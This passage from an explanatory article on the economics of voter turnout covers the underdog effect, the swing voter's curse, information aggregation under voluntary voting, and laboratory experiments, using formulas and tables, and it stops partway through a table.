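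In their example, a 90 percent majority faces a 10 percent minority with much stronger feelings. The minority wins if it cares more than nine times as much. If it cares ten times as much, the ratio in brackets is 9/10, and A gets about 0.93 votes for each of B's. B's supporters then vote at 9.7 times the rate of A's, just above the factor of 9 they need.

The result is uncertain in an electorate of ordinary size because the expected totals are close. Suppose a full-strength supporter of B values victory as much as the highest voting cost. With a million people, A can then expect about 544 votes and B about 583, and B wins with probability of about 0.88. With a hundred million people, that probability rises to 0.99.

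Compulsory voting would prevent this. If everyone has to vote, A wins by 90 to 10 however strongly each side feels. Under voluntary voting, people who hardly care abstain, so turnout reflects strength of feeling, which ballots don't record.

Krishna and Morgan find that a supermajority rule shifts this balance by the square of the required vote ratio. Suppose A needs two thirds of the votes, or two votes for each of B's. When the race is close under this rule, a vote for B is about twice as likely to be pivotal as a vote for A. B therefore benefits from both the higher threshold and his supporters' greater incentive to vote. A wins a large election only if her supporters' total gain is more than four times that of B's supporters.

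### Is the minority's victory an error?

On the preference reading of the jury theorem, A is the better candidate because most of the electorate prefers her. B's victory in the 90-to-10 example is therefore a clear failure, because nine in ten people get the candidate they didn't want.

If "better" means the greater total gain, the conclusion is reversed. If a victory for A is worth 1 to each of her 90 supporters and a victory for B is worth 10 to each of his 10, A's victory is worth 90 in total and B's is worth 100. Full turnout would elect A, the worse candidate by this measure, while the turnout gap elects B.

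Neither standard is an error in the arithmetic of the other. A person who thinks that citizens have an equal claim to decide will count heads, and one who thinks that elections should do the most good will want to count stakes as well. (If one candidate is objectively correct, as in Condorcet's own use of the theorem, strength of feeling is evidence only if people who feel strongly are also better judges.)

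The case for counting stakes also requires turnout to measure them well, but turnout measures only how large they are relative to the cost of voting. Krishna and Morgan assume that costs are independent of which candidate people prefer and how strongly. Suppose instead that A's supporters live further from the polls, so their costs are spread between 0 and 2 rather than 0 and 1. This has the same effect on the result as halving v_A. If A has 55 percent support and both sides care equally, she gets only about 42 percent of the ballots and loses, which is an error by both standards.

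### How fragile is the utilitarian result?

Even if voting costs are independent of preference, their distribution near zero matters a lot. Krishna and Morgan's result requires that the density of costs is positive at zero and that nobody has a negative cost. Myatt objects that this is a knife-edge assumption. In many populations, people with almost no voting cost may be rare, and the density may rise from zero as costs approach some typical level.

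Myatt uses a family of distributions in which the fraction of people with a cost below c is $c^{1/\delta}$. Uniform costs correspond to δ = 1. Smaller values of δ mean fewer people with very low costs, and as δ goes to zero everyone's cost becomes the same. With known popularity, r_A is proportional to $(v_A P_A)^{1/\delta}$, so A gets more votes than B in a large electorate if

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\delta}>\frac{v_B}{v_A}$$

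This agrees with the utilitarian condition only if δ = 1. For a 10 percent minority to win, its supporters must care nine times as much with uniform costs, three times as much if δ is 1/2, and 81 times as much if δ is 2. If δ is 1/2 and they care four times as much, B wins although A's victory would bring more than twice the total gain. Myatt thinks that the case with δ below 1 is the more realistic one when turnout is below half, and in this case voluntary voting is biased against the more popular candidate. (If both sides care equally, the condition holds for any positive δ, so the majority still wins.)

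The size of the electorate can also affect whether the utilitarian candidate wins. In the published version of *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, Krishna and Morgan (2015) allow that size to vary much more widely than earlier models did. They identify conditions on the distributions of values, costs and electorate sizes under which the utilitarian candidate wins, and show that other outcomes are possible when those conditions don't hold.

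The theorem relies heavily on turnout falling almost to zero, as a case that the 2012 draft excludes shows. Suppose that there is a 1 percent chance that the electorate has only ten members. A vote then keeps a real chance of being pivotal, however large the electorate is otherwise. Turnout is no longer limited to people whose voting costs are close to zero, so the higher parts of the cost distribution also affect who wins. The example is not realistic for a national election, because nobody is this unsure about the size of the electorate.

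Real turnout doesn't shrink like that, and people who vote out of duty easily outweigh the effect. In the 90-to-10 example, about 1,130 people out of a million vote. If just 1 percent of each side voted out of duty, A would get 9,000 votes from them and B 1,000. The minority's stronger feelings would then not change the result unless they also made its members feel a stronger duty to vote.

Two other results weaken the case for leaving turnout to voters' own calculations. Krasa and Polborn (2009), in *Is mandatory voting better than voluntary voting?*, show that in a large enough electorate, policies that increase turnout are almost always efficient. The toss-up example with voting costs from 0.01 to 1 illustrates why. Two thirds of the electorate favours A, yet she wins only half the time, so a modest rise in turnout on both sides could make her victory nearly certain at little cost per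 person.

The other result applies when everyone already knows which candidate is more popular. *Generalized majority rules* (Faravelli and Man, 2020) finds that many voting rules then do as well as simple majority as the electorate grows without bound. With a 2-to-1 majority and equal stakes, for example, Krishna and Morgan's squared threshold implies that A wins a very large election under any rule that requires less than about 58.6 percent of the vote. But in a large enough electorate, every rule does worse than simply appointing the candidate with the expected majority.

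In the earlier example with a million people and costs from 0 to 1, A loses with a probability of about 0.0009. Her victory satisfies about 333,000 more people than B's would, so the risk of her losing lowers the expected number of satisfied people by about 300. Appointing A would remove this risk. However, the comparison is unfair to elections because it assumes that people already know what an election is supposed to find out.

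### When nobody knows who is ahead

If voters are unsure how popular the candidates are, the underdog effect has a different cause. In Myatt's model, A's support share p is itself uncertain, with a mean of $\bar p$. A close result can then occur only if p is near the value p* at which the two sides cast equal numbers of votes:

$$p^*=\frac{r_B}{r_A+r_B}$$

Whatever the expected result, A is about as likely to be one vote behind as one vote ahead, because the two results correspond to only slightly different values of p. The proof by matching results therefore no longer shows an advantage for the underdog. But someone who favours B takes her own preference as a sign that B may be more popular than most people think, so she considers a close race more likely than A's supporters do.

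By Bayes' rule, A's supporters weight each possible value of p by $p/\bar p$, and B's supporters weight it by $(1-p)/(1-\bar p)$. At p* the ratio of the two pivotal chances is

$$\frac{P_A}{P_B}=\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\times\frac{1-\bar p}{\bar p}=\frac{(1-\bar p)\,r_B}{\bar p\,r_A}$$

This is the ratio of B's expected votes to A's. When popularity was known, it was only the square root of that ratio, so the underdog effect is stronger here.

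If everyone has the same cost and stakes, P_A and P_B must again be equal, which requires p* to equal $\bar p$. A then wins only if she is more popular than people expected. Myatt gives the example of a city of 100,000 people, 75,000 of whom can vote, where a poll puts A's support between 57 and 62 percent. If people are willing to vote when they have a 1 in 2,500 chance of changing the result, more than half of them vote. At an overall turnout of 50 percent, about 42 percent of A's supporters and 62 percent of B's turn out. The poll leaves practically no doubt that most people prefer A, but she wins only about half the time.

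Differences in cost soften this result, as they do when popularity is known. With uniform costs, A's expected votes exceed B's in the ratio

$$\sqrt{\frac{\bar p\,v_A}{(1-\bar p)\,v_B}}$$

If A's supporters are expected to outnumber B's 2 to 1 and the stakes are equal, A thus gets about 1.41 votes for each of B's, instead of 1.59. In the city, A needs about 55 percent support to win, and the poll makes it nearly certain that she has it. But if people expect her to have two-thirds support and she actually has 55 percent, she loses, because with that expectation she needs about 59 percent.

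Strength of feeling can matter even more in Myatt's model than in Krishna and Morgan's. If voting costs are equal and a candidate is exactly as popular as people expect, the underdog effect fully offsets the advantage of popularity, and the side that cares more wins. A 10 percent minority can then win by caring slightly more than the majority, rather than nine times as much. Myatt concludes that a candidate does better with a small group of fanatical supporters than with a large group of lukewarm ones.

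When the candidates' support is uncertain, an election can reveal which one the majority prefers, but it may still perform poorly. Suppose that A's support is equally likely to be anywhere from 45 to 75 percent, and that stakes are equal. A has a majority with probability 5/6. With equal costs, she wins only half the time, and on average 57.5 percent of people get the candidate they want. Appointing A without an election would satisfy 60 percent on average. With uniform costs, the election also satisfies about 60 percent, no better than appointing her.

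In Myatt's model, a large electorate has substantial turnout only if the stakes grow with its size. *Altruism and Voting* also has such stakes, but its voters are uncertain about something different. They know that A has the majority, but not what fraction of each side is altruistic enough to consider voting. If voting costs everyone the same, the minority's altruists vote at a higher rate than the majority's, by a factor of √(p/(1 − p)), as long as some altruists on both sides stay home.

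For a 2-to-1 majority this factor is 1.41, so B wins if the fraction of altruists among his supporters is more than 1.41 times the fraction among A's. If the two fractions are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, B wins about 35 percent of the time. If altruists on both sides voted at the same rate, he would win 25 percent of the time. A larger electorate doesn't reduce the minority's chances, because the uncertainty is about whole groups rather than individual voters.

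## Does abstention do harm when voters share a goal but differ in information?

Condorcet was mainly interested in voters who want the same thing and disagree only about which candidate will provide it. Economists call such votes common-interest elections. A jury comes close if all its members want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent.

When voters share a goal but differ in information, abstention often helps, even though everyone who stays home keeps some evidence from the group. People with weak evidence have reason to leave the decision to people with stronger evidence, and the resulting turnout gap need not stop a large electorate from choosing the better candidate. Abstention can do harm if turnout itself depends on which candidate is better, or if becoming informed takes effort or money.

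### Why a juror may vote against her own evidence

In 1996 David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed that sincere voting is usually not an equilibrium when everyone has to vote, even if everyone shares the same goal. A rational voter asks which option is probably better in the cases where her vote would be pivotal. In those cases the other votes are evenly split, and what she can infer from that about the other voters' evidence can outweigh her own evidence.

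The effect is strong in a jury of twelve that convicts only if all twelve vote guilty. Suppose each juror's private impression of the case is right with probability 0.6, and guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand. A juror who thinks the defendant innocent can change the verdict only if the other eleven vote guilty. If they vote sincerely, there are eleven impressions of guilt against her one of innocence, so the odds of guilt are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and she should vote guilty.

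If all jurors did this they would convict everyone, so that isn't an equilibrium either. In equilibrium, jurors who think the defendant is innocent sometimes vote guilty. Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2014), in *Compulsory versus Voluntary Voting*, cite an early experiment on such juries in which 30 to 50 percent of subjects voted against their own information.

Under majority rule, sincere voting can fail if evidence for one candidate is more reliable than evidence for the other. In these models, either A or B may be the better candidate, and nobody knows beforehand which. Krishna and Morgan (2009), in a draft of *Voluntary Voting*, give an example with three voters. If A is better, all three receive a signal for A. If B is better, each receives a signal for B with some probability, say 0.6, and otherwise a misleading signal for A. A single signal for B therefore proves that B is better.

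Now take a voter with a signal for A, and suppose the other two vote sincerely. Her vote changes the outcome only if they disagree, which means one of them has a signal for B. So whenever her vote matters, B is better, and she should vote for B.

### The swing voter's curse

A voter who distrusts her own signal can also abstain, which is often better than voting against it. Here is how accurate the three voters are, if A and B are equally likely to be better:

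| Behaviour | Right if A is better | Right if B is better | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes sincerely | 100% | 64.8% | 82.4% |
| Everyone votes, and holders of A signals vote for B 10% of the time | 97.1% | 70.6% | 83.8% |
| Holders of A signals abstain 45% of the time | 95.4% | 78.1% | 86.7% |

The second row is the equilibrium if everyone has to vote, and the third is an equilibrium if abstention is allowed and free. Abstaining weakens the misleading signals without adding votes for B when A is better. In that case, A loses only if all three voters abstain and she loses the coin toss.

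Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1996) showed in *The Swing Voter's Curse* that poorly informed people may strictly prefer to abstain even when voting costs nothing and they favour one of the candidates. In a group of three voters, for example, one might know which candidate is better, while the other two share only a hunch that A is better, which is right with probability 0.7. If both vote for A, they outvote the expert whenever she disagrees, and the group is right 70 percent of the time. If one of them abstains, the vote is tied when B is better, and breaking the tie at random raises accuracy to 85 percent. If both abstain, the expert decides alone and the group is always right.

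Each of the two less informed voters is more likely to be right than a coin toss. But they face the swing voter's curse: a vote for A from either of them changes the result only if the expert has voted for B, and in that case the vote is a mistake.

Abstaining can do harm when some voters are partisans, who vote for one candidate whatever the evidence. If a partisan of A replaces one of the two people who have a hunch, the other should vote for B, even though she thinks A is more likely to be better. Her vote cancels the partisan's and leaves the decision to the expert, so the group is always right. If she abstained, the partisan and the expert would tie whenever B is better, and B would then win only half the time.

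### Two signals of unequal strength

Krishna and Morgan (2012), in the published version of *Voluntary voting*, combine this kind of reasoning with voting costs. Each citizen receives a private signal, a or b, which is independent of the others' once we fix which candidate is better. Let r be the probability of signal a if A is better, and s the probability of signal b if B is better. Krishna and Morgan (2008), in an early draft of *Voluntary Voting*, illustrate the idea with r = 0.75 and s = 0.60:

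| | If A is better | If B is better |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of signal a | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Probability of signal b | 0.25 | 0.60 |

If each candidate is equally likely to be the better one, a voter with signal a should believe that A is better with probability 0.75/(0.75 + 0.40), or 0.65. A voter with signal b should believe that B is better with probability 0.60/(0.60 + 0.25), or 0.71. Signal a is more accurate in the sense that it appears more often when its candidate is better, but it is weaker evidence because it is also common when B is better.

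Suppose first that everyone has to vote and votes sincerely. A can expect 75 percent of the votes if A is better, but B can expect only 60 percent if B is better. A tie among the other voters is therefore more likely when B is better, by a factor of 1.28 (0.24/0.1875) for every pair of them. In a committee of five, a member with signal a should still vote for A. In a committee of seven, the three pairs of other members are enough to outweigh that signal. With 100 other voters, a tie is about 230,000 times as likely if B is better.

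Now make voting voluntary and give each citizen a private cost of voting, between 0 and 1 as a fraction of the value of the right result. Costs don't depend on signals. People then follow a cost threshold for each signal: those with signal a vote if their cost is at most c_a, and those with signal b vote if it is at most c_b. At the threshold, the cost equals the expected benefit of voting:

$$c_a=0.65\,\Pr(\text{vote for A pivotal}\mid A\text{ better})-0.35\,\Pr(\text{vote for A pivotal}\mid B\text{ better})$$

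$$c_b=0.71\,\Pr(\text{vote for B pivotal}\mid B\text{ better})-0.29\,\Pr(\text{vote for B pivotal}\mid A\text{ better})$$

The second term in each line is the harm a vote does if the voter is wrong.

If both groups voted at the same rate, close results would still be more likely when B is better. A vote for B would then be worth more than a vote for A, and holders of signal b would have more reason to vote. Krishna and Morgan prove that they always vote at the higher rate in equilibrium. (Unlike in the underdog effect, the quality of the evidence creates this gap.)

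The gap also makes sincere voting rational. If holders of signal a vote less often, a tie between the candidates means that signal a is more common than signal b, which is less discouraging news about A than an equal split of signals would be.

The proof that nobody wants to vote against her signal relies on comparing close results. Apart from ties, a vote for B is pivotal when A is one vote ahead, and a vote for A is pivotal when A is one vote behind. A is more often one ahead when A is the better candidate. So if A is probably better when a vote for A is pivotal, A is even more likely to be better when a vote for B is pivotal. A voter with signal a who is willing to bear a cost to vote for A must believe that A is probably better when a vote for A is pivotal, so she would expect a vote for B to do harm.

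### How lopsided may turnout be?

As the electorate grows, the share of people who vote falls to zero, as the paradox of voting suggests, but the number of votes grows without bound. If that number levelled off, a vote would keep some positive expected benefit. A growing electorate would contain ever more people whose costs were below that benefit, so they would vote. Krishna and Morgan show that the number of votes grows without bound whatever the shape of the cost distribution near zero, as long as costs reach down to zero. If they don't, the number of voters stays limited, as it does when interests conflict, and even a huge electorate can make mistakes.

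A large number of sincere votes is not enough for the right result, since the two groups vote at different rates. Call these rates t_a and t_b. If A is better, she wins a large election if r·t_a exceeds (1 − r)·t_b. If B is better, he wins if s·t_b exceeds (1 − s)·t_a. The better candidate therefore wins in both cases if

$$\frac{1-r}{r}<\frac{t_a}{t_b}<\frac{s}{1-s}$$

With r = 0.75 and s = 0.60, the ratio can lie between 1/3 and 1.5. The lower limit is 1/3 because 75 percent of citizens favour A when she is better, and 1/3 is the critical turnout ratio for a candidate with that level of support.

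Equilibrium keeps the ratio well inside this range. Krishna and Morgan let the size of the electorate vary randomly around a mean of n (with a Poisson distribution), which makes the two vote totals independent. If A expects x votes and B expects y, the probability of a tie is then approximately

$$\frac{e^{-(\sqrt{x}-\sqrt{y})^2}}{\sqrt{4\pi\sqrt{xy}}}$$

In a large election the exponent matters far more than anything else. If it shrank the chance of a tie much more when A is better, a pivotal vote would almost certainly mean that B is better. Holders of signal a would then do harm by voting and would stay home. If it shrank the chance much more when B is better, holders of signal b would stay home. Both groups vote in equilibrium, so the exponents must match in the limit:

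$$\sqrt{r\,t_a}-\sqrt{(1-r)\,t_b}=\sqrt{s\,t_b}-\sqrt{(1-s)\,t_a}$$

Both sides are positive. (Giving them opposite signs would require a negative value for √(t_a/t_b).) Collecting terms and squaring gives

$$\frac{t_a}{t_b}\to\left(\frac{\sqrt{1-r}+\sqrt{s}}{\sqrt{r}+\sqrt{1-s}}\right)^2=\left(\frac{1.275}{1.498}\right)^2\approx 0.72$$

This is the limit in Krishna and Morgan's paper. Their numerical example, with an expected electorate of 100, r = 3/4 and s = 2/3, gives turnout rates of 15.2 and 18.1 percent. The ratio of these rates is 0.84, already close to the limit of 0.83 for those signals.

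At a ratio of 0.72, the better candidate gets about the same share of the ballots whichever candidate that is:

| Better candidate's share of the ballots | If A is better | If B is better |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes sincerely | 75% | 60% |
| Limiting turnout ratio of 0.72 | 68.5% | 67.5% |

The turnout gap takes votes from A, who has votes to spare when she is the better candidate. When B is better, the gap widens his lead, which would otherwise be narrower than A's lead when she is better.

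The derivation does not directly use the assumption that voting costs are independent of signals. If voting were somewhat more trouble for people with signal a, fewer of them would vote at first, but each vote for A would then be worth more, which would lead more of them to vote. A turnout gap therefore tends to correct itself among voters who share a goal and respond to their chance of being pivotal. This correction does not occur between groups with opposed interests, because neither group benefits when the other's turnout improves.

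Core voters weaken this correction. Suppose 3 percent of people with signal a and 10 percent of those with signal b always vote, and do so sincerely. The ratio of these turnout rates is 0.3, just below 1/3. In an electorate of a million where A is the better candidate, she would get about 22,500 of these votes and B would get 25,000. B would almost certainly win, and the chance of being pivotal would be far too small to bring out many other voters.

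Krishna and Morgan try to reconcile the model with real turnout. In their example with an expected electorate of 400,000, about 40 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other vote, much as in US congressional elections without a presidential race. But the example assumes a cost distribution in which 42 percent of citizens have a voting cost below 10^−1500 of the value of the right result. These citizens are effectively core voters, so the example does little to explain why so many people vote.

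### Is voluntary voting better than full turnout?

If voting is free, all holders of signal b vote in equilibrium and some holders of signal a abstain. The limiting ratio is again 0.72. For 100 people with the signals above, sincere voting at full turnout gives the wrong result about 1.1 percent of the time. The error rate falls to about 0.1 percent under compulsory voting by strategic voters, some of whom vote against their signals, and to about 0.03 percent under partial turnout at the limiting ratio.

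A group can do better by ignoring some of its evidence. A small drop in turnout among people with signal a causes some errors when A is better and prevents some when B is better. The drop changes the result only in near-ties, which are more common when B is better, so it can prevent more errors than it causes. Krishna and Morgan derive a group size above which full turnout with sincere voting is never optimal. For r = 0.75 and s = 0.60, that size is only six expected voters.

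Krishna and Morgan argue that allowing abstention helps because it gives the group more strategies to choose from. When everyone wants the same result and voting is free, the group's best strategy is also an equilibrium, because any change that helped one voter would help them all. For committees of 5 to 15 members with r = 0.9 and s = 0.6, Krishna and Morgan find that allowing abstention raises the chance of a correct decision by about 3 percentage points.

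When voting takes time and effort, voluntary voting is reliably better than compulsory voting only in large electorates. There, the right candidate almost always wins under either system, and voluntary voting is less of a burden because only people who can vote easily take part. In a small group, voluntary voting may not be better, since each member ignores how her vote benefits the others and may stay home too readily.

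### Voters with different degrees of expertise

In *Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray 2013), citizens differ in expertise. Each citizen's opinion is right with probability q, which is between 0.5 and 1, and she knows her own q. Voting is free, and opinions are equally reliable whichever candidate is better.

The better candidate is likely to be ahead, so the underdog effect makes a vote for the worse one pivotal more often, by the square root of the ratio of expected votes in a large electorate. Suppose the people who vote are right with average probability m. A citizen should join them if her odds of being right make up for the greater influence of a mistaken vote:

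$$\frac{q}{1-q}\ge\sqrt{\frac{m}{1-m}}$$

If expertise is spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, the threshold is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The 59 percent of the electorate above it are right 85 percent of the time on average.

Many citizens vote even though a large electorate contains many others who know more, because a vote is pivotal only if a surprisingly large number of those better-informed people are wrong. The square root also keeps the threshold well below the voters' average. McMurray's second example has few experts and many poorly informed people, and 52 percent vote. In his third, nobody is right more than 51 percent of the time, and turnout is 56 percent. Even if a fifth of citizens were infallible and the rest had evenly spread expertise, half of the fallible ones would still vote.

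Turnout is uneven here too, but it helps the better candidate. In the first example, 75 percent of citizens favour her. Two thirds of them vote, compared with about a third of those who favour the worse candidate, so she receives 85 percent of the votes.

McMurray proves that the best possible level of turnout is an equilibrium. Ideally, the group would give more weight to votes from people with more expertise. Ballots don't record expertise, but people whose expertise falls below a certain threshold can give their vote a weight of zero by staying home. If one of them votes out of duty, she makes the group's decision slightly worse, even though her opinion is better than a coin toss. Discouraging someone just above the threshold from voting also makes the decision worse.

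Turnout is therefore a poor measure of how well an electorate decides. If the people who already vote become better informed, others have more reason to defer to them, so turnout falls while accuracy rises. If people just below the threshold for voting learn more, turnout and accuracy both rise.

Turnout of 50 to 60 percent is weak evidence for the model, although it looks realistic. The first two examples imply victory margins of 70 and 52 percent. McMurray considers the third, with a margin of 1 percent, the most typical of public elections, but its voters are barely more likely to be right than if they flipped a coin. Real voters also have conflicting interests, which make them less willing to defer to one another, and they may overrate their expertise, which raises turnout.

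### When turnout depends on who is right

Krishna and Morgan assume that the expected number of citizens and their voting costs are the same whichever candidate is better. Without this assumption, a large electorate can elect the worse candidate.

Ekmekci and Lauermann (2022), in *Information aggregation in Poisson elections*, study elections in which the expected number of voters depends on which candidate is better. They find additional equilibria in which the same candidate wins whether or not he is better. The winner is the candidate who is better when fewer people are expected to vote.

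Suppose that 1,000 people are expected to vote if A is better, and 750 if B is better. Suppose also that everyone expects nearly all of them to vote for B, with A getting 5 percent of the votes if A is better and 2 percent if B is better. B's expected lead is 900 votes if A is better, but only 720 if B is better. A tie is extremely unlikely in both cases, but it is more than ten billion times as likely if B is better. A voter who considers what her vote could change should therefore assume that B is better unless she has overwhelming evidence for A. So most people vote for B, as everyone expected.

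Ekmekci and Lauermann call this the participation curse. Turnout contains information about which candidate is better, so the electorate has more evidence than in the standard model but may not use it.

Abstention doesn't remove these equilibria, and voters' own costs can create them. Ekmekci and Lauermann consider a vote on an economic reform. Voting is free for some citizens and costly for the rest, and the share who can vote for free depends on the state of the economy, which also determines whether the reform is a good idea. In a large electorate, only those with no costs vote, so the number of voters depends on whether the reform is a good idea, and the curse can arise.

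The result shows only that information can be lost. Roger Myerson proved in 1998 that an equilibrium in which the better candidate wins always exists as well. For the bad equilibrium, people must expect nearly everyone else to vote the same way and must draw subtle conclusions from an event that almost never happens. However, if very strong signals are possible, some bad equilibria are stable, so a small change in behaviour wouldn't be enough to escape them.

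### When information costs effort

So far we have assumed that citizens receive their signals without effort. If they have to work for them, a large electorate may end up with little information to combine. Suppose everyone has to vote, and each person can either study the candidates and be right with probability 0.6 or toss a coin. If everyone else studies, a person who also studies raises the group's accuracy by 2.0 percentage points in a group of 11 but by only 0.1 points in a group of 101. If people study only when it raises the group's accuracy by at least one point, everyone in the group of 11 will study, but not everyone in the group of 101.

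Bhattacharya and colleagues note that under compulsory majority voting, for a given cost of information, accuracy first rises and then falls as the group grows. Allowing abstention removes some uninformed votes but doesn't add information. In the groups that Michelini, Haret and Grossi study, people can abstain, but accuracy still stops rising with size if everyone knows how many others vote. This happens because there are too few informed votes, and it would happen even if turnout were equal.

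Abstention may also affect how much people learn. In an experiment by Victoria Shineman, which Bhattacharya and colleagues cite, compulsory voting increased the incentive to cast an informed vote. But Krishna and Morgan point out that higher turnout makes each vote less likely to be pivotal, which makes information less valuable to the voter.

### What people do in the laboratory

Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2010), in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, ran the first laboratory test of Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory. Subjects either knew which option was better or had no information about it. The experiment varied the share of partisans and the prior odds. Uninformed subjects behaved as if they understood the curse, and they adjusted their behaviour to offset the partisans, though not completely. Individual behaviour varied, but turnout, victory margins and the accuracy of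 the group's decisions were close to the theory's predictions.

The results of other experiments are more mixed. In one by Rebecca Morton and Jean-Robert Tyran, which Bhattacharya and colleagues cite, non-experts sometimes deferred to experts more than they should have. McMurray cites another, by Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa, in which subjects failed to vote strategically even in a very simple setting.

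Bhattacharya and colleagues tested Krishna and Morgan's model with 216 students at the University of Pittsburgh. In each of 20 rounds, the computer assigned groups of nine to a red jar or a blue jar with equal probability. The red jar held 90 percent red balls, and the blue jar held 60 percent blue balls. Each student privately drew a ball and voted on which jar the group had. Everyone in the group earned a dollar if the majority was right and half a dollar for a tie. The instructions did not mention voting.

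One third of the students had to vote, one third could abstain for free, and one third received a bonus of up to 10 cents for abstaining, which acted as a cost of voting. A blue ball is the stronger evidence, so people with blue balls should vote more often, and those with red balls should sometimes vote against their signal if they have to vote. The table gives predictions first and observations second:

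| | Compulsory | Voluntary, free | Voluntary, costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-ball voters who voted blue | 16%; 10% | 0%; 5% | 0%; 4% |
| Turnout with a red ball | – | 54%; 71% | 27%; 41% |
| Turnout with a blue ball | – | 100%; 94% | 55%; 70% |
| Correct group decisions | 90%; 86% | 93%; 90% | 85%; 84% |

People voted against a red ball significantly more often when they had to vote. When they could abstain, those with blue balls voted more often than those with red balls in every session, as predicted. The ratio of red-ball to blue-ball turnout was 0.76 when voting was free and 0.58 when it was costly. Both ratios are far above 1/9, the level below which a large electorate would choose wrongly when the jar was red.

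Subjects voted more often than predicted, except for people with blue balls who could vote for free. The excess shrank somewhat with practice, most clearly when voting was costly. Excess voting by people with red balls did the most damage. Groups with the blue jar and free voting were right only 80 percent of the time, instead of the predicted 91. When everyone had to vote, these groups were right 73 percent of the time, instead of 85, because too few people with red balls voted for blue.

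The three systems ranked in the predicted order of accuracy, but the differences were not statistically significant over all rounds. The experiment had only four sessions per system and groups of nine, so it is a much better test of how people respond to the rules than of which rules are best.

The predictions for costly voting also show why Krishna and Morgan's preference for voluntary voting need not extend to small groups. If all nine members had to vote, at an average cost of 5 cents each, their expected earnings after costs would be about 85.3 cents each. Under voluntary voting they would be about 84.6 cents, because members would lose more from extra mistakes than they saved on voting costs.

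## Which side turns out more in experiments?

The underdog effect is the prediction that the less popular side votes at a higher rate when both sides face the same costs and stakes. Experimenters test this by dividing people into two groups. Everyone in the group that casts more votes wins a prize, and anyone who votes pays a cost. In one kind of experiment, minorities voted at a slightly higher rate, as predicted, but in most others, majorities voted at a higher rate. Even where minorities had higher turnout, the difference was far too small for them to win a large election.

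### Nine voters with private costs

*The Paradox of Voter Participation?* (Levine and Palfrey, 2007) reports elections with 3 to 51 voters. Turnout was higher in the smaller group, fell as the electorate grew, and rose when the groups were close in size. *Turnout and Power Sharing* (Herrera, Morelli and Palfrey, 2014) combined some of the 2007 study's nine-voter elections with new ones of the same design.

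Each person in these elections received 100 points if her group won and 50 for a tie. The computer drew a new voting cost for her before each election, and only she knew it. The highest possible cost was 55 points in some elections and 30 in others. The instructions did not mention voting. People chose X (voting) or Y (abstaining), and those who chose Y received their voting cost as a bonus. The sizes of the two groups stayed the same for at least 50 elections in a row, but people moved between them at random.

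The table gives predictions first and observations second:

| Split | Highest cost | Minority turnout | Majority turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 55 | 46%; 48% | 45%; 45% |
| 6–3 | 55 | 41%; 44% | 37%; 40% |
| 7–2 | 55 | 38%; 33% | 30%; 28% |
| 5–4 | 30 | 60%; 62% | 72%; 64% |
| 6–3 | 30 | 51%; 51% | 52%; 52% |
| 7–2 | 30 | 45%; 49% | 40%; 36% |

In the first two rows, which come from Levine and Palfrey, minority turnout was 3 to 4 percentage points higher than majority turnout, close to the prediction. These two gaps are weak evidence on their own, since each turnout rate has a standard error of 2.5 to 3 points. But Kuo and Wang (2013), in *The Use of Strategy Methods in Experimental Pivotal-Voting Game*, also found an underdog effect in nine-voter elections with private costs, although more people voted than the theory predicted.

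In the 5–4 elections with low costs, the theory predicts higher turnout in the majority. If nearly everyone votes, a member of the majority expects the others to tie at four votes each, so her vote decides the election. A member of the minority expects to be behind by five votes to three, so her vote wouldn't change the result. The earlier proof of the underdog effect doesn't apply here because it assumes group sizes are random. In the experiment, however, the two sides voted at almost the same rate.

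At the turnout rates Levine and Palfrey observed, a minority of three beats a majority of six about 25 percent of the time, counting a tie as half a win. If both sides had voted at the overall rate of 41 percent, the minority would still have won about 22 percent of the time. So most upsets in groups this small come from chance, and the underdog effect adds only about 3 percentage points.

### When groups share power

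Herrera and colleagues also ran elections in which each group received a share of the 100 points equal to its share of the votes. Every vote then affects how the points are divided, and an extra vote usually has a larger effect when it comes from the minority. If the minority has one vote and the majority has three, another minority vote raises the minority's share from 25 to 40 percent, while another majority vote raises the majority's share only from 75 to 80 percent.

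Minorities had a much larger turnout advantage when the groups shared power than under winner-take-all rules. In the 7–2 elections with voting costs of up to 55 points, 52 percent of the minority and 32 percent of the majority voted under power sharing, compared with 33 and 28 percent under winner-take-all. The two minority members made up 22 percent of the electorate but cast about 31 percent of the votes under power sharing and 25 percent under winner-take-all.

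Herrera and colleagues call this partial compensation, because the minority's higher turnout makes up for only part of its smaller numbers. They prove that compensation is partial under both power sharing and winner-take-all if voting costs start at zero and have the same distribution in both groups. In a very large electorate with uniformly distributed costs and a 2-to-1 majority, the minority votes at 1.41 times the majority's rate under power sharing and 1.26 times under winner-take-all.

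### Majorities that vote at a higher rate

Experiments in which everyone has the same voting cost have mostly failed to find the underdog effect. In *Public Opinion Polls, Voter Turnout, and Welfare*, Großer and Schram (2008) placed 288 students in electorates of twelve. In each of 100 rounds, the computer divided each electorate into two groups of at least three. Each member of the winning group earned 4 tokens, each member of the losing group earned 1, and voting cost 1 token. In half of the electorates, a poll revealed the exact size of both groups before the vote.

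With polls, the majority voted at a higher rate than the minority at every uneven split. According to *On Public Opinion Polls*, this difference is not statistically significant, so the experiment is better evidence against an underdog effect than for higher turnout by the majority. About 40 percent of people voted overall, compared with 11 percent in equilibrium. Majorities won more than half of the elections at every uneven split, and polls made a majority of seven significantly more likely to win.

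Agranov and colleagues list two other experiments in which majorities voted more. In a 2015 study by Kartal, turnout also fell when voting cost more, as predicted. But the other experiment, Duffy and Tavits's *Beliefs and Voting Decisions* (2008), had no majority, because each team always had ten members. Instead, a coin toss before each round gave one team the advantage of winning any tie. In theory, 47 percent of the favoured team and 53 percent of the other team should vote, but the favoured team voted at a higher rate in all seven sessions.

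The experiment by Agranov and colleagues tests the underdog effect more severely, because its predicted turnout gaps are much larger than Levine and Palfrey's. In each election, the computer chose red or blue as the more popular colour, and each of nine people then preferred that colour with probability two thirds. Everyone whose colour won received $2, and voting cost 25 or 50 cents. In some sessions, a "perfect poll" told people which colour the computer had chosen. Here are the turnout rates in those sessions, again with predictions first:

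| Cost of voting | Expected minority | Expected majority |
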